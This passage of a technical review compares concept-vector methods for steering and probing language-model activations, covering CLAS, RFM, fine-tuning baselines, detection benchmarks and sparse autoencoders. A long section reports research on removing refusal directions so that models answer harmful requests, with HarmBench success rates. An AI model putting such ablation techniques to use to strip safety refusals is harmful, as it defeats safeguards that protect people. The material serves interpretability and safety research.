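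The paper compares CLAS with two methods that train a small number of new parameters. LoRA adds a low-rank matrix to a model's weights, and ReFT adds a learned low-rank change to its activations. The ReFT variant tested has the same formula as CLAS, but it also learns the direction v from the example answers, while CLAS gets v from labelled prompts. The comparison therefore tests the effect of getting v from labelled prompts.

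With ten example answers, CLAS averaged 79.3% over the four models, LoRA 68.8% and ReFT 68.3%. With 100, LoRA was ahead at 85.0%, against 82.7% for CLAS and 82.3% for ReFT. With 450, CLAS led again by one or two points. CLAS therefore has a large advantage only when example answers are very scarce. Even the ten-answer comparison is not equal, because CLAS also built its vectors from up to 200 labelled prompts per task that the fine-tuning methods never used. Labelled prompts are easier to make than good answers, so being able to use them is still a practical benefit.

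LoRA's score fell from 85.0% to 81.2% when the number of answers rose from 100 to 450. This suggests that its training settings, which were the same for every method and task, did not suit the larger dataset. Hsu and colleagues applied LoRA to only one weight matrix per layer. They tried higher ranks, but these gave no consistent gains.

The ten-answer averages also include JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, where LoRA and ReFT scored between 0% and 2% and CLAS between 65% and 88%. The example answers for this task contain only the opening of a compliant reply. A fine-tuned model might learn to write that opening and stop, in which case the low scores would be due more to the training data than to fine-tuning. Without this task, CLAS still led on three models, but LoRA was within a point of it on Llama-3.1-8B, and both fine-tuning methods beat CLAS on Llama-3.2-1B.

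On Qwen2.5-7B, asking for the behaviour in a plain prompt worked about as well as CLAS on the ten tasks other than JailbreakBench, with an average of 86.8% for prompting and 86.3% for CLAS. On JailbreakBench, prompting scored 13% and CLAS 88%. Matching the prompt is impressive as a demonstration, because the steered models never received the request. But a user who can simply ask would benefit from steering only where the model would refuse.

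### Steering with random directions

CLAS works even with a random direction, which is the surprising result in the table. At a fixed strength, random vectors scored 28.8%, only slightly above the unsteered models' average of about 23%. With learned strengths, random vectors scored 61.9%, and on Qwen2.5-7B they beat fixed-strength RFM vectors by seven points. Steering a single coordinate of the activation at every layer worked about as well.

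The direction matters much more for some tasks than for others. The next table shows the gain in points over the unsteered model, averaged over the four models. The tasks are ordered by how much CLAS adds to fixed-strength steering with RFM vectors.

| Task | Desired behaviour | RFM, fixed strength | RFM, CLAS | Random, CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | answer once although told to repeat | 54 | 89 | 90 |
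| GSM8K | reason step by step although told not to | 18 | 52 | 50 |
| MNMT | translate a quote into Chinese and French | 26 | 47 | 56 |
| MMLU | answer correctly although told to be wrong | 36 | 57 | 56 |
| JailbreakBench | answer harmful requests | 53 | 72 | 27 |
| TLDR | write a first-person summary | 24 | 33 | 6 |
| LeetCode | write C++ | 57 | 62 | 62 |
| Alpaca | follow instructions without the chat format | 19 | 22 | 2 |
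| IMDb | turn a negative review positive | 75 | 77 | 37 |
| ToxicChat | refuse toxic requests | 34 | 34 | 32 |
| Grandiloquent | use very complex vocabulary | 75 | 70 | 7 |

The four tasks that improved most with CLAS account for more than three quarters of its total improvement, and on all four a random direction did about as well as the RFM's or better. The RFM's direction was clearly needed for complex vocabulary, positive reviews, summaries, instruction-following and overcoming refusal, but on most of these a fixed strength did nearly as well as a learned one.

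In three of the top four, the model would show the desired behaviour anyway if the prompt didn't instruct otherwise, so steering may only have to make it disregard that instruction. Random vectors at a fixed strength also gained a little on Repetition and MMLU, which fits this explanation. Disregarding an instruction can't explain C++ or the translations, where the learned strengths must carry information about the target. They can do so because c depends on the whole activation, and the later layers can respond to a signal whose size varies from token to token, whatever its direction.

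High accuracy with CLAS therefore doesn't show that v represents the concept. Showing that requires either fixed-strength steering, where random directions fail, or a comparison with random directions under the same learned strengths.

### Extraction method against the other choices

Davarmanesh and colleagues tested five extraction methods at five token settings on Llama-3.1-8B, all with yes-or-no labels. Averaged over the methods, the score ranges from 25.8% at the word "assistant" to 69.4% at the token chosen by attention, a difference of about 44 points. Averaged over the token settings, it ranges from 37.4% for linear regression to 51.1% for the RFM, a difference of 14 points. The four methods other than linear regression are within 6 points of each other. Hsu and colleagues found that three extraction methods differ by 2 points at a fixed strength and by 3 points with CLAS, while switching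 from a fixed strength to CLAS adds 8 to 13 points.

Which method does best also depends on the token. The RFM leads at both markers and at the token chosen by attention, logistic regression leads at the line break, and linear regression leads at the word "assistant". A trial that reads a single token may therefore partly measure which method suits that token. The JavaScript trial in the previous section, where the difference of means and PCA did badly on Llama, read one token per prompt, and nobody has repeated it with other tokens.

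Someone whose difference-of-means vector steers poorly should therefore try other tokens and strengths before replacing the method. The RFM leads most clearly in the expert class and by less under CLAS. Attention labels may widen the gap to the simpler methods, but the only comparison so far is with linear regression, the weakest of them. No one has combined the improvements yet, since Hsu and colleagues read the last token of each prompt and used yes-or-no labels.

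## Detection tests on labelled text

Concept vectors can also detect a concept in text, and testing this needs no judge model. In their 2025 preprint, Beaglehole and colleagues tested detection on seven benchmarks, using the same kind of vectors they used to steer the models. The RFM usually did slightly better than the linear probes. In August 2026, a team at Leiden University that was not involved in developing the RFM found that the probes did better every time.

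### Combining the layers

A detector that uses only one layer's concept vector ignores every other layer, and the best layer differs between concepts. Beaglehole and colleagues use all the layers, in two stages. First they train a predictor on each layer, as they do for steering, and keep its top few concept vectors. They project a text's activations on these vectors and join the projections from all layers into one list:

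z = (v₁,₁ · h₁, v₁,₂ · h₁, v₂,₁ · h₂, v₂,₂ · h₂, …)

Here h₁ is the text's activation at layer 1, and v₁,₂ is the second concept vector of that layer. A second predictor, which can be a linear regression, a logistic regression or another RFM, then learns to turn z into a yes or a no. For Llama-3.1-8B with two vectors per layer, z has 64 numbers, compared with 131,072 in the original activations. The team used one to three vectors per layer for yes-or-no concepts and six for a benchmark with six classes.

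The second stage must be trained on texts that were not used to train the first. Each layer's predictor has fitted the labels of its own training texts, so its projections separate those texts better than new ones. A second predictor trained on these projections would give too much weight to the layers that overfitted most.

Most of the results are F1 scores. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really contain the concept, recall is the share of texts with the concept that the detector flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

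F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy can be misleading when a concept is rare. In ToxicChat, a set of user messages to chatbots, fewer than one message in ten is toxic. A PCA-based detector on Gemma-2-9B had 92.6% accuracy but an F1 of only 0.16, because it missed nearly all the toxic messages.

### The seven benchmarks

The table shows F1 scores on Gemma-2-9B, the only model for which the preprint's appendix covers all seven benchmarks. Column headings give the method that found the vectors, followed by the method that combined the layers. GPT-4o judged the texts directly.

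| Benchmark | What the detector looks for | RFM, then RFM | RFM, then linear | Linear, then linear | Logistic, then logistic | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | false answers to questions | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.661 |
| HaluEval General | false replies to general queries | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.695 | 0.602 | 0.661 |
| FAVA | several types of factual error | 0.633 | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.437 | 0.660 |
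| HaluEval-Wild | which of six types a query belongs to | 0.559 | 0.636 | 0.545 | 0.573 | 0.404 |
| AgentHarm | harmful requests to an AI agent | 0.720 | 0.788 | 0.725 | 0.759 | 0.127 |
| ToxicChat | toxic messages | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.710 | 0.705 | 0.544 |
| TruthGen | false statements | 0.875 | 0.888 | 0.885 | 0.858 | 0.899 |

The fairest comparison is between "RFM, then linear" and "linear, then linear", because only the vectors differ. The RFM vectors scored 0.003 to 0.091 higher on six of the seven benchmarks and slightly lower on ToxicChat. The results were more even on the two Llama models, for which the preprint reports three benchmarks. There, the RFM vectors led by about 0.02 on AgentHarm, trailed by 0.02 to 0.04 on ToxicChat and were within 0.01 of the linear ones on TruthGen.

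The largest lead, on HaluEval-Wild, is the least reliable. Each test set had only 50 queries, and accuracy varied by about seven percentage points between random splits. Averaging over 20 splits helps, but they all came from the same 600 queries. When the detectors used only their best single layer, the RFM, linear regression and logistic regression all had accuracies between 65.4% and 66.5%. Most of the detectors that combined layers did worse, probably because the second stage had only 250 training examples. FAVA's test sets had 100 texts each, and accuracy varied by four to five points.

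The AgentHarm results are stronger evidence but not decisive. The published accuracies are all multiples of 1/352, which suggests 352 test requests and a standard error of about two points. The best detector with RFM vectors beat the best purely linear or logistic one by 2.0 to 3.4 points on each of the three models, which is mild evidence for the RFM. The choice of second stage mattered more. On Llama-3.1-8B, detectors with RFM vectors scored 0.815 when linear regression combined the vectors and 0.689 when another RFM did.

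The methods performed similarly on HaluEval, which has much larger test sets. All the detectors that combined layers were between 92.9% and 93.8% accurate on Llama. The range on Gemma was wider, from 88.5% to 92.4%, and logistic regression was the most accurate.

The RFM had its clearest advantage on HaluEval General. The team trained each layer's predictor on question-answering data and tested it on replies to general queries. With the best single layer on Llama, the RFM was 82.0% accurate and logistic regression was 71.0% accurate. The gap on Gemma was similar, at 83.0% against 72.8%. Logistic regression's F1 on Gemma was only 0.342, so it missed most of the false replies. A badly placed threshold could cause these misses even if logistic regression's vector ranked the replies reasonably well.

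The size of that gap depends on the baseline. On Gemma, linear regression was 79.1% accurate and the PCA-based detector was 83.2% accurate, slightly better than the RFM. Combining the layers raised logistic regression to 80.2%. The gap between RFM and linear vectors shrank to 1.6 points when a linear regression combined both. The experiment also tests only partial transfer, because the second stage learned from labelled general replies.

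### Detectors against judge models

Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that their detectors always beat asking the same model directly and mostly beat GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current judge models. GPT-4o also got no labelled examples, and for most benchmarks it got only a short yes-or-no question, while the detectors were trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples.

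On AgentHarm, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 53.1% and an F1 of 0.127, which implies that it correctly flagged only about 12 harmful requests in the test set of 352. It probably needs a better prompt or a lower threshold, but the preprint reports neither change. The preprint also lists identical GPT-4o scores for HaluEval and HaluEval General, which looks like a copying error in one of them.

GPT-4o beat all four Gemma-based detectors in the table on FAVA and TruthGen. It may have had an advantage on TruthGen, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote many of the statements. On ToxicChat, a small model trained for that benchmark scored 0.772, ahead of every detector built on activations. The best of those detectors, which used linear regression in both stages, scored 0.754.

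The detectors' practical advantage is that they need little extra computation. A language model computes its activations anyway, so monitoring its conversations adds a few dozen projections per text, whereas a judge model has to process every text again.

### Directions learned by fine-tuning

Hsu and colleagues tested whether directions learned by fine-tuning can also detect concepts. LoRA and ReFT, the two fine-tuning methods in their steering trials, each learned one direction per layer from ten example answers. The team projected the last token's activation onto each direction and trained a linear model on the resulting number, using up to 100 labelled prompts. They then tested it on up to 100 others. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over their 11 tasks and four language models. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

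| Direction | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 95.4 | 98.8 |
| LoRA | 71.7 | 93.8 |
| ReFT | 69.9 | 93.2 |
| Random | 66.8 | 91.0 |

The LoRA and ReFT directions detected concepts only slightly better than random ones, although both methods had steered the models well. Hsu and colleagues present this as an advantage of CLAS, their method with a learned steering strength, because its RFM vectors work for both detection and steering. The result also complements Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best detectors are often not the best steering vectors, since here directions that steered well were poor detectors.

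The comparison favours the RFM, though. Its vectors came from prompts labelled for the concept, which is what the test measures, while LoRA and ReFT were trained without those labels. For both fine-tuning methods, the team tested only the direction added to the activations. ReFT also learns a vector that determines, from the activation, how much of that direction to add. That vector is a more likely place to find the concept, if ReFT represents it at all, but nobody has tested it as a detector. The same applies to the vector c that CLAS uses to set its steering strength.

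The high scores for random directions show that these tasks are easy. In the C++ task, for instance, the prompts ask for either C++ or Python, and these requests differ in so many ways that almost any direction separates them a little. Choosing the best layer also raises the score by chance, but not enough to explain 91%. With 100 test prompts and 80 layers, random guessing would reach about 62% at its best layer. The team did not report how well logistic regression or the difference of means detected the concepts, so this test can't rank the RFM against them either.

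### The Leiden study

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared RFM vectors with linear probes on sentences from company reports and news articles. The concepts were the environmental, social and governance (ESG) topics that investors use to assess companies. Three experts labelled 2,000 sentences for each topic. The paper tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B, Qwen-3-14B and Gemma-4-31B.

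The RFM detector takes the top five eigenvectors of the AGOP at every layer and computes the cosine similarity between each vector and the activation of the prompt's last token. It averages these similarities over all layers, then over the five vectors, to get one score per sentence. The threshold was set on a validation set of 500 sentences. The first vector was also scored alone.

Their probe resembles the two-stage detector in the preprint. A ridge regression on each layer produces a score, and a logistic regression combines the scores from all the layers. The table shows each method's accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models, with both methods trained on the same 1,000 sentences and tested on the same 500.

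| Topic | Linear probe | First RFM vector | Mean of five RFM vectors | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 94.4 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 90.8 |
| Social | 90.2 | 84.8 | 80.7 | 81.8 |
| Governance | 86.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 | 80.5 |

The probe was more accurate than either RFM score in all 12 combinations, and it beat the first vector by an average of 4.3 points. Five of these leads were statistically significant after correcting for the 12 comparisons. The first vector alone beat the mean of five in nine of the 12 combinations. Hazenoot and colleagues write that they had expected the RFM to be stronger, so they are unlikely to have set up the test to favour the probe. They relate the result to AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders.

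A word-count classifier that uses no language model was 85.6% accurate on governance, while the best RFM score on any of the four models in the study's main results was 84.6%. The word-count classifier had more training data, because the team tested it by cross-validation on all 2,000 sentences. The probe trained on 100 labels matched the first RFM vector trained on 1,000 in seven of the 12 combinations. The study does not show how the RFM performs with 100 labels.

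The team also tested whether the scores measure how much of a text is about a concept. They assembled ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences about the topic, and calculated the rank correlation between each method's score and the number of on-topic sentences. The correlation was 0.82 to 0.93 for a probe that averaged the activations of all tokens and 0.41 to 0.83 for the mean of five RFM vectors. Much of this gap may come from the averaging, which suits a task about proportions. Compared with the probe that had done best on single sentences, the RFM did worse in seven combinations and better in five.

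Several differences between the two methods turn out to matter little:

- **Training data.** The study's headline probe results come from cross-validation, which trains on 1,600 sentences at a time. The table above uses the rerun on the RFM's own split, and the probe still won throughout.
- **Choice of token.** The probe could use the last token, the average over tokens or the maximum, while the RFM always used the last. On the social topic, a probe restricted to the last token was still 3.6 to 5.8 points ahead of the first RFM vector on every model.
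- **Threshold.** Picking the RFM's threshold on the test sentences themselves, which is cheating in its favour, raised its accuracy by only 1.3 points on average.

The prompt around each sentence, which the team calls a wrapper, had a larger effect. The probe and the RFM used different wrappers in ten of the 12 combinations, so the team tried seven wrappers on the governance topic with three models, using the same one for both methods each time. The probe beat the first vector in 20 of the 21 cases and the mean of five in all 21. The first vector's accuracy varied by 7.6 to 9.0 points between wrappers, and the last-token probe's by 3.2 to 4.8. Prompts that defined governance worked much better than the bare sentence, so it is worth trying several prompts before judging an RFM detector.

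### Reconciling the results

In both studies, detection from a model's activations usually worked better than asking the model directly. The Leiden probe beat the models' own answers in all 12 combinations. The first RFM vector did so in nine, and the three exceptions were all on Qwen-3-8B.

The two groups disagree about which method is better, most likely because they combine layers differently. Beaglehole and colleagues train a second predictor to combine layers for both RFM vectors and probes. Hazenoot and colleagues train one only for the probe, and weight every layer and every vector equally in the RFM score. Equal weights can lower accuracy substantially. Suppose five scores have independent noise of the same size, and the first separates the two classes by 3 standard deviations while the other four separate them by 0.5 each. If the classes are equally common, the first score alone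 is right 93% of the time, the plain average of all five 87%, and the best weighting 94%. This would explain why the mean of five vectors usually did worse than the first vector, and averaging over layers could lower accuracy in the same way.

In the preprint's ToxicChat test on Llama-3.1-8B, the RFM's F1 was 0.566 with the best single layer and 0.722 with the second stage, in which another RFM combines the layers. A gain a third as large on the ESG sentences could close most of the 4.3-point gap, though F1 and accuracy are not directly comparable.

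The baselines also differ. The RFM's clearest win in the preprint was over logistic regression, which the preprint did not tune. The Leiden probe uses a strong, fixed penalty on standardised activations, which usually works better with several thousand coordinates and only 1,000 sentences. The type of text may also matter. Topics such as the environment have a characteristic vocabulary, so a linear method can find them easily and a nonlinear predictor has little to add. False answers and harmful requests are harder to recognise from their words.

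Even so, some of the conflict remains. With the same second stage for both kinds of vector, the preprint's RFM vectors matched or beat linear ones on most benchmarks, whereas the Leiden vectors lost in every combination. If unequal treatment of the layers fully explains the gap, then feeding the RFM projections on the ESG sentences into the probe's second stage should remove it. If the gap persists, the preprint's small leads probably depend on its benchmarks or on how the methods were tuned. The experiment would need little computing time, since the RFM runs took a median of 12 minutes per model and topic on three to five consumer graphics cards.

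Neither study tested the difference of means as a detector. Theory suggests it should be worse than a probe when the noise is correlated, but it can evidently work. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports that difference-of-means vectors extracted from synthetic stories, for 1,036 pairs of concepts related to AI safety, detect their concepts in natural chat and web text.

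## Refusal and the question of one direction or several

The steering trials described so far used a single vector per concept at each layer. Researchers have studied whether one vector is enough mainly for refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request. Developers train models to refuse for safety, so it matters how easily someone with access to the activations could switch refusal off.

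Two tests show whether a direction controls refusal, and a direction can pass one but fail the other. The addition test shifts activations along the direction while the model reads harmless requests, and checks whether the model starts refusing them. The removal test sets every activation's projection on the direction to zero while the model reads harmful requests, and checks whether the model stops refusing them.

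### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found a single difference-of-means vector between harmful and harmless instructions that affected refusal. Removing it made the models answer many harmful requests they had almost always refused, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests, including one about yoga that a model described as too dangerous to discuss.

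Removing the direction had small side effects. In the largest model from each of five families, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

Removal worked much better on some models than on others. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it succeeded 78% of the time on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 it succeeded 4% of the time with the developer's default instructions in the prompt and 63% without them.

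Arditi and colleagues call the work an "existence proof" and acknowledge that the vector may represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Their procedure picked the best candidate vector for each model, so it could not show whether other directions would also have worked.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found other directions that do work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they used gradient descent through the language model to search for directions that pass both tests and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. They found sets of perpendicular directions for which any mixture with non-negative weights also controls refusal. The mixtures from each set form a cone, and the cones had up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions in a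 cone became less effective, and more quickly in smaller Qwen models than in larger ones.

Perpendicular directions can still interfere with each other. When the team removed one, the activations' alignment with another often changed at later layers, because those layers compute from whatever is left. The team therefore searched for directions that don't disturb each other, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together bypassed refusal more often, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-of-means direction.

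The team acknowledges a weakness in the search, which optimised every direction toward the same example answers. The researchers had generated those answers by steering with the difference of means. The directions may therefore be different ways of producing the same behaviour.

A cone in which every direction works alone is compatible with the 2024 finding, because one direction is still enough, even though it is not unique. The claim that refusal needs several directions is stronger. To see the difference, suppose refusal depends on two coordinates, and harmless prompts are at (0, 0).

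- **One direction is enough.** Harmful prompts are at (1, 1), and the model refuses when the coordinates add up to more than 1.5. Removing either coordinate leaves a total of 1, so the model complies. Removing any direction between the two axes also works, which makes this a two-dimensional cone.
- **Several directions are needed.** Harmful prompts come in two kinds, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model refuses when either coordinate exceeds 0.4. The difference of means is (0.71, 0.71), and removing it turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), which the model still refuses. No other single direction stops both kinds of refusal, but removing both coordinates does.

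In both cases, adding (0.71, 0.71) to a harmless prompt with enough strength causes a refusal, so the addition test alone can't show how many directions a model uses.

### What ranked eigenvectors add

The difference of means and a linear probe each return one vector, while an RFM's matrix has a top eigenvector and lower-ranked ones. Davarmanesh and colleagues write that earlier steering work kept only the top eigenvector. Keeping more gives nested subspaces, so a researcher can remove one direction, then three, then five, and see when the model stops refusing.

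Zhu and colleagues' theorem supports this use, although its conditions don't hold for activations. It concerns the subspace that the top eigenvectors span together, not the meaning of each one. In the x₁x₂ example, any direction in the plane could be the top eigenvector.

In the refusal experiments, the predictor also learns whether a prompt is harmful, not whether the model will refuse it, so an eigenvector may reflect something that has no effect on whether the model refuses.

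### Removing one, three and five directions

Winninger presented the main study of this kind at a workshop in July 2026. He did not invent the RFM, but he has a stake in the result because he tested his own modified version of the algorithm. He used Qwen 2.5 7B and four sizes of Qwen 3, a family of models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

He compared the RFM with the difference of means, Wollschläger and colleagues' cone optimisation, and a topic-cluster method, which sorts harmful prompts by subject and computes a separate difference of means for each group. An attempt counted as successful only if the model agreed to the request and supplied harmful information. The table gives the success rates in percent after one, three and five directions were removed.

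| Model | Unedited | Difference of means (1) | Cone optimisation (1 / 3 / 5) | Topic clusters (1 / 3 / 5) | RFM (1 / 3 / 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 67 / 72 / 72 | 62 / 74 / 74 | 77 / 75 / 96 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 76 / 78 / 79 | 75 / 79 / 79 | 73 / 72 / 94 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 / 56 / 56 | 45 / 63 / 91 | 52 / 83 / 92 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0 | 7 | 23 / 28 / 34 | 2 / 22 / 37 | 20 / 62 / 73 |
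| Qwen 3 14B | 0 | 6 | not run | 0 / 9 / 12 | 6 / 17 / 19 |

With one direction, the RFM had no consistent advantage. It led by 10 points on Qwen 2.5 7B, trailed the difference of means by 7 on the smallest model, and was within 3 points of the best method on the other three. With five directions, it had the highest success rate on every model, although the topic clusters were only one point behind on Qwen 3 4B. This lead comes from the lower-ranked eigenvectors.

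The best evidence that refusal can depend on several directions comes from Qwen 3 8B. Removing one direction led the model to give harmful answers to at most 23% of requests, whichever method found the direction. With the RFM, this success rate rose from 20% for one direction to 62% for three and 73% for five. The other two methods stayed below 40% even with five, so the evidence for several directions in this model comes almost entirely from the RFM.

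None of the methods had much effect on the 14B model. Refusal in that model may involve more than five directions, or the methods may have missed the right ones. Winninger suggests that larger models encode complex behaviours in more dimensions. The 14B result fits that idea but doesn't establish it, since adding directions hardly helped.

Arditi and colleagues found that one direction was enough in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is older and much larger than the Qwen 3 model. This also suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. The two models differ in training as well as size. In a reasoning model, refusal may be determined during reasoning, but all the vectors came from activations recorded before the model had written anything. Winninger proposes studying how these directions change during reasoning as future work.

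### Random directions and general ability

Winninger removed random directions to check whether removing any part of the activations could make a model more compliant by damaging it. On Qwen 3 1.7B, the success rate rose from 22% to 45%, so some of the effect in that model is probably not specific to refusal. On the 8B and 14B models, removing up to ten random directions changed nothing.

This control is weaker than it looks because, in a space of about 4,000 dimensions, five random directions contain on average only about 0.1% of an activation's squared length. The RFM's directions can contain far more, because Winninger's starting matrix confines them to a small space that includes the directions along which activations vary most. A stricter control would remove random directions drawn from that space.

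Winninger also tested the edited models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Qwen 3 8B kept its score after he removed several directions, which suggests that its loss of refusal was not due to general damage. The 14B model's score fell, and he can't explain why. That model also kept most of its refusals. Together, these results suggest that the procedure removed the wrong directions from the 14B model.

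### Adding the lower-ranked eigenvectors

Winninger tested whether each of the first five eigenvectors is a refusal direction by adding them one at a time in Qwen 3 8B and checking whether the model refused harmless requests. The first eigenvector caused refusals, as expected. The second caused refusals on some prompts but soon made the output meaningless. The third and fourth had no clear effect, and the fifth never caused a refusal at any strength he tried.

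The lower-ranked eigenvectors also had little effect when he removed them without the first. They matter mainly in combination with it. In a cone, by contrast, every direction works by itself, and in the example with two kinds of harmful prompt, adding either coordinate causes a refusal.

There are several possible explanations:

- The lower-ranked eigenvectors may help the model to recognise harmful requests without causing the refusal. Removing them could then weaken the signal that leads to refusal, while adding them would not be enough to produce it.
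- Each eigenvector must be perpendicular to those ranked above it, so it may be a mixture of several features of the prompt and not a single feature that the model uses.
- The refusal response may need an activation pattern that a push along one direction can't create.

Winninger is unsure whether the asymmetry comes from a mistake in his implementation or from a wrong picture of the refusal subspace. He also reports that the eigenvalues did not clearly predict how much each direction affected the model, so a researcher can't infer the number of refusal directions from the eigenvalues alone. The detection results from Leiden also support this, since the first eigenvector usually beat the mean of five.

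### Judges, data and tuning

Winninger calls measurement the study's main problem. Two judge models, one lenient and one strict, scored the answers and agreed 84% of the time. Their scores changed with the wording of their instructions, and some answers are hard even for people to classify, such as those that agree to help but contain nothing useful. Disagreement of this size could account for gaps of a few points in the table. It is unlikely to explain the rise from 20% to 73% on Qwen 3 8B, because a judge's bias should affect scores similarly regardless of the number of directions.

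The comparison between methods has other problems. The test requests came from HarmBench, which was also one of five sources for the prompts used to find the RFM directions, so the two sets may overlap. Cone optimisation used a different set of harmful prompts and was run with Qwen 3's reasoning turned off, although the edited models apparently reasoned when tested. The RFM's lead over cone optimisation may therefore be partly due to better-matched training data.

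Winninger also calls his method for choosing the RFM's settings and the layers "extremely basic". Better choices might change the results, especially for the 14B model. All five models come from one developer, and Winninger does not claim that the findings extend to other models.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are incomplete or beyond their abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means vector for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of vectors typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

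Adding the vectors hid these differences. Ten of the 11 vectors made all three models refuse at least 88% of harmful requests and at least 85% of harmless ones. The style of refusal varied, such as a moral objection or a complaint about missing information. But the team had chosen strengths that produced very high refusal rates, so the test had little room to show differences in refusal rate between the vectors.

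Removing one vector at a time stopped 0–14% of refusals on Gemma 2 9B, 14–39% on Llama 3 8B and 1–74% on Qwen 7B. Removing a single vector computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81%, 70% and 87% of refusals from the same models. In these models, removing one direction is enough to stop most refusals if it is computed from varied prompts. But varied prompts were not enough to make the difference of means work on Qwen 3 8B, where Winninger's data covered many topics and four languages.

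The choice of method also changes the direction found, as it did for truthfulness and sentiment. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares cases where a small model declined to answer with cases where it answered wrongly. The cosine between the probe's direction and the difference of means was 0.46, an angle of about 63 degrees. That is far above chance, but the two directions clearly differ.

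Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, propose a stricter way to count directions. Under their definition, a behaviour has t steering dimensions if both addition and removal improve with each direction up to t, and neither improves much after that. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with directions from three simple methods: clustering, PCA and a related matrix decomposition that does not subtract the average first. One direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training. All three methods found such a direction on Qwen, but PCA failed on Llama, possibly because subtracting the average removes much of the refusal signal.

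Refusals caused by an instruction to refuse everything were much harder to control. Removing up to five directions had little effect on Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent. The directions for safety refusals hardly affected these refusals. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal by instruction has a richer geometry, but the methods may have missed the right directions. The instruction also stays in the prompt, so later layers can attend to it again after each removal.

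Wang and colleagues did not test the RFM or a reasoning model. By their criterion, Winninger's results on Qwen 3 8B don't show that refusal has five dimensions, or even three, because using more directions improved removal but not addition.

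## Comparison with sparse autoencoder features

The methods compared so far all start from a concept the researcher has named, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions without labels. No published study appears to test RFM vectors and SAE features side by side, so the evidence on how they compare is indirect. Most of it comes from AxBench, a January 2025 benchmark on which SAE features steered poorly, and from later attempts to pick better SAE features.

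### Naming a concept or discovering one

An RFM can produce a vector for any concept that a researcher can illustrate with labelled prompts, whereas an SAE may have no feature for that concept. Beaglehole and colleagues consider isolating a specific concept, such as harmfulness, to be the main difficulty with unsupervised methods.

*Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are good at discovering unknown concepts, though it concedes that they may be worse at acting on known ones. An auditor who doesn't know which concepts bias a model's decisions can't write labelled prompts for them, but can look through an SAE's features for candidates.

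An SAE also has separate directions for reading and writing a feature, whereas an RFM uses one vector for both. The SAE's encoder weights determine how active each feature is, and its decoder contains the direction that each feature adds to the activation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the encoder as the detector and use the decoder directions to represent concepts, citing Haufe's work on filters and patterns.

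Researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary, and a larger dictionary may split one broad feature into several narrower ones (feature splitting). Winninger points out that the number of SAE features can therefore grow indefinitely, while an RFM can return at most as many perpendicular directions as an activation has coordinates.

When an SAE splits a concept into several features, any one of them can be a poor steering vector. Suppose a concept has the direction (1, 0), and the SAE has split it into features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Steering along (0.8, 0.6) with strength 1 moves the activation 0.8 toward the concept and 0.6 in an unrelated direction. Steering along both features with strength 0.5 each moves it by (0.8, 0), because the unrelated parts cancel. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports results that fit this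 example. Using only the features with the highest statistical scores did not give the best steering, and features close to a linear probe's direction tended to steer about as well as the top-scoring ones. Finding features this way requires a probe, and therefore labels.

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, rates SAEs as much more computationally demanding than methods that extract chosen concepts directly. Google has released Gemma Scope, a collection of trained SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, so researchers who use those models don't have to train their own. An RFM could in principle cover as many concepts as an SAE. UC San Diego gives a figure of under a minute per concept, so 16,000 concepts, the size of one of Gemma Scope's smaller dictionaries, would take up to 11 days on one graphics processor. Writing labelled prompts for all of them would be harder.

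### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with prompting, fine-tuning and simpler extraction methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They also tested their own method, ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept from example texts, but they did not test an RFM.

The steering test uses 500 concepts for each layer, and each concept is the description of an SAE feature. This helps the SAE, because every concept comes with a matching feature that a real user would have to search for. But a wrong description puts only the SAE at a disadvantage, because the other methods learn from texts written to fit the description.

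The steered model answers general instructions, and a judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

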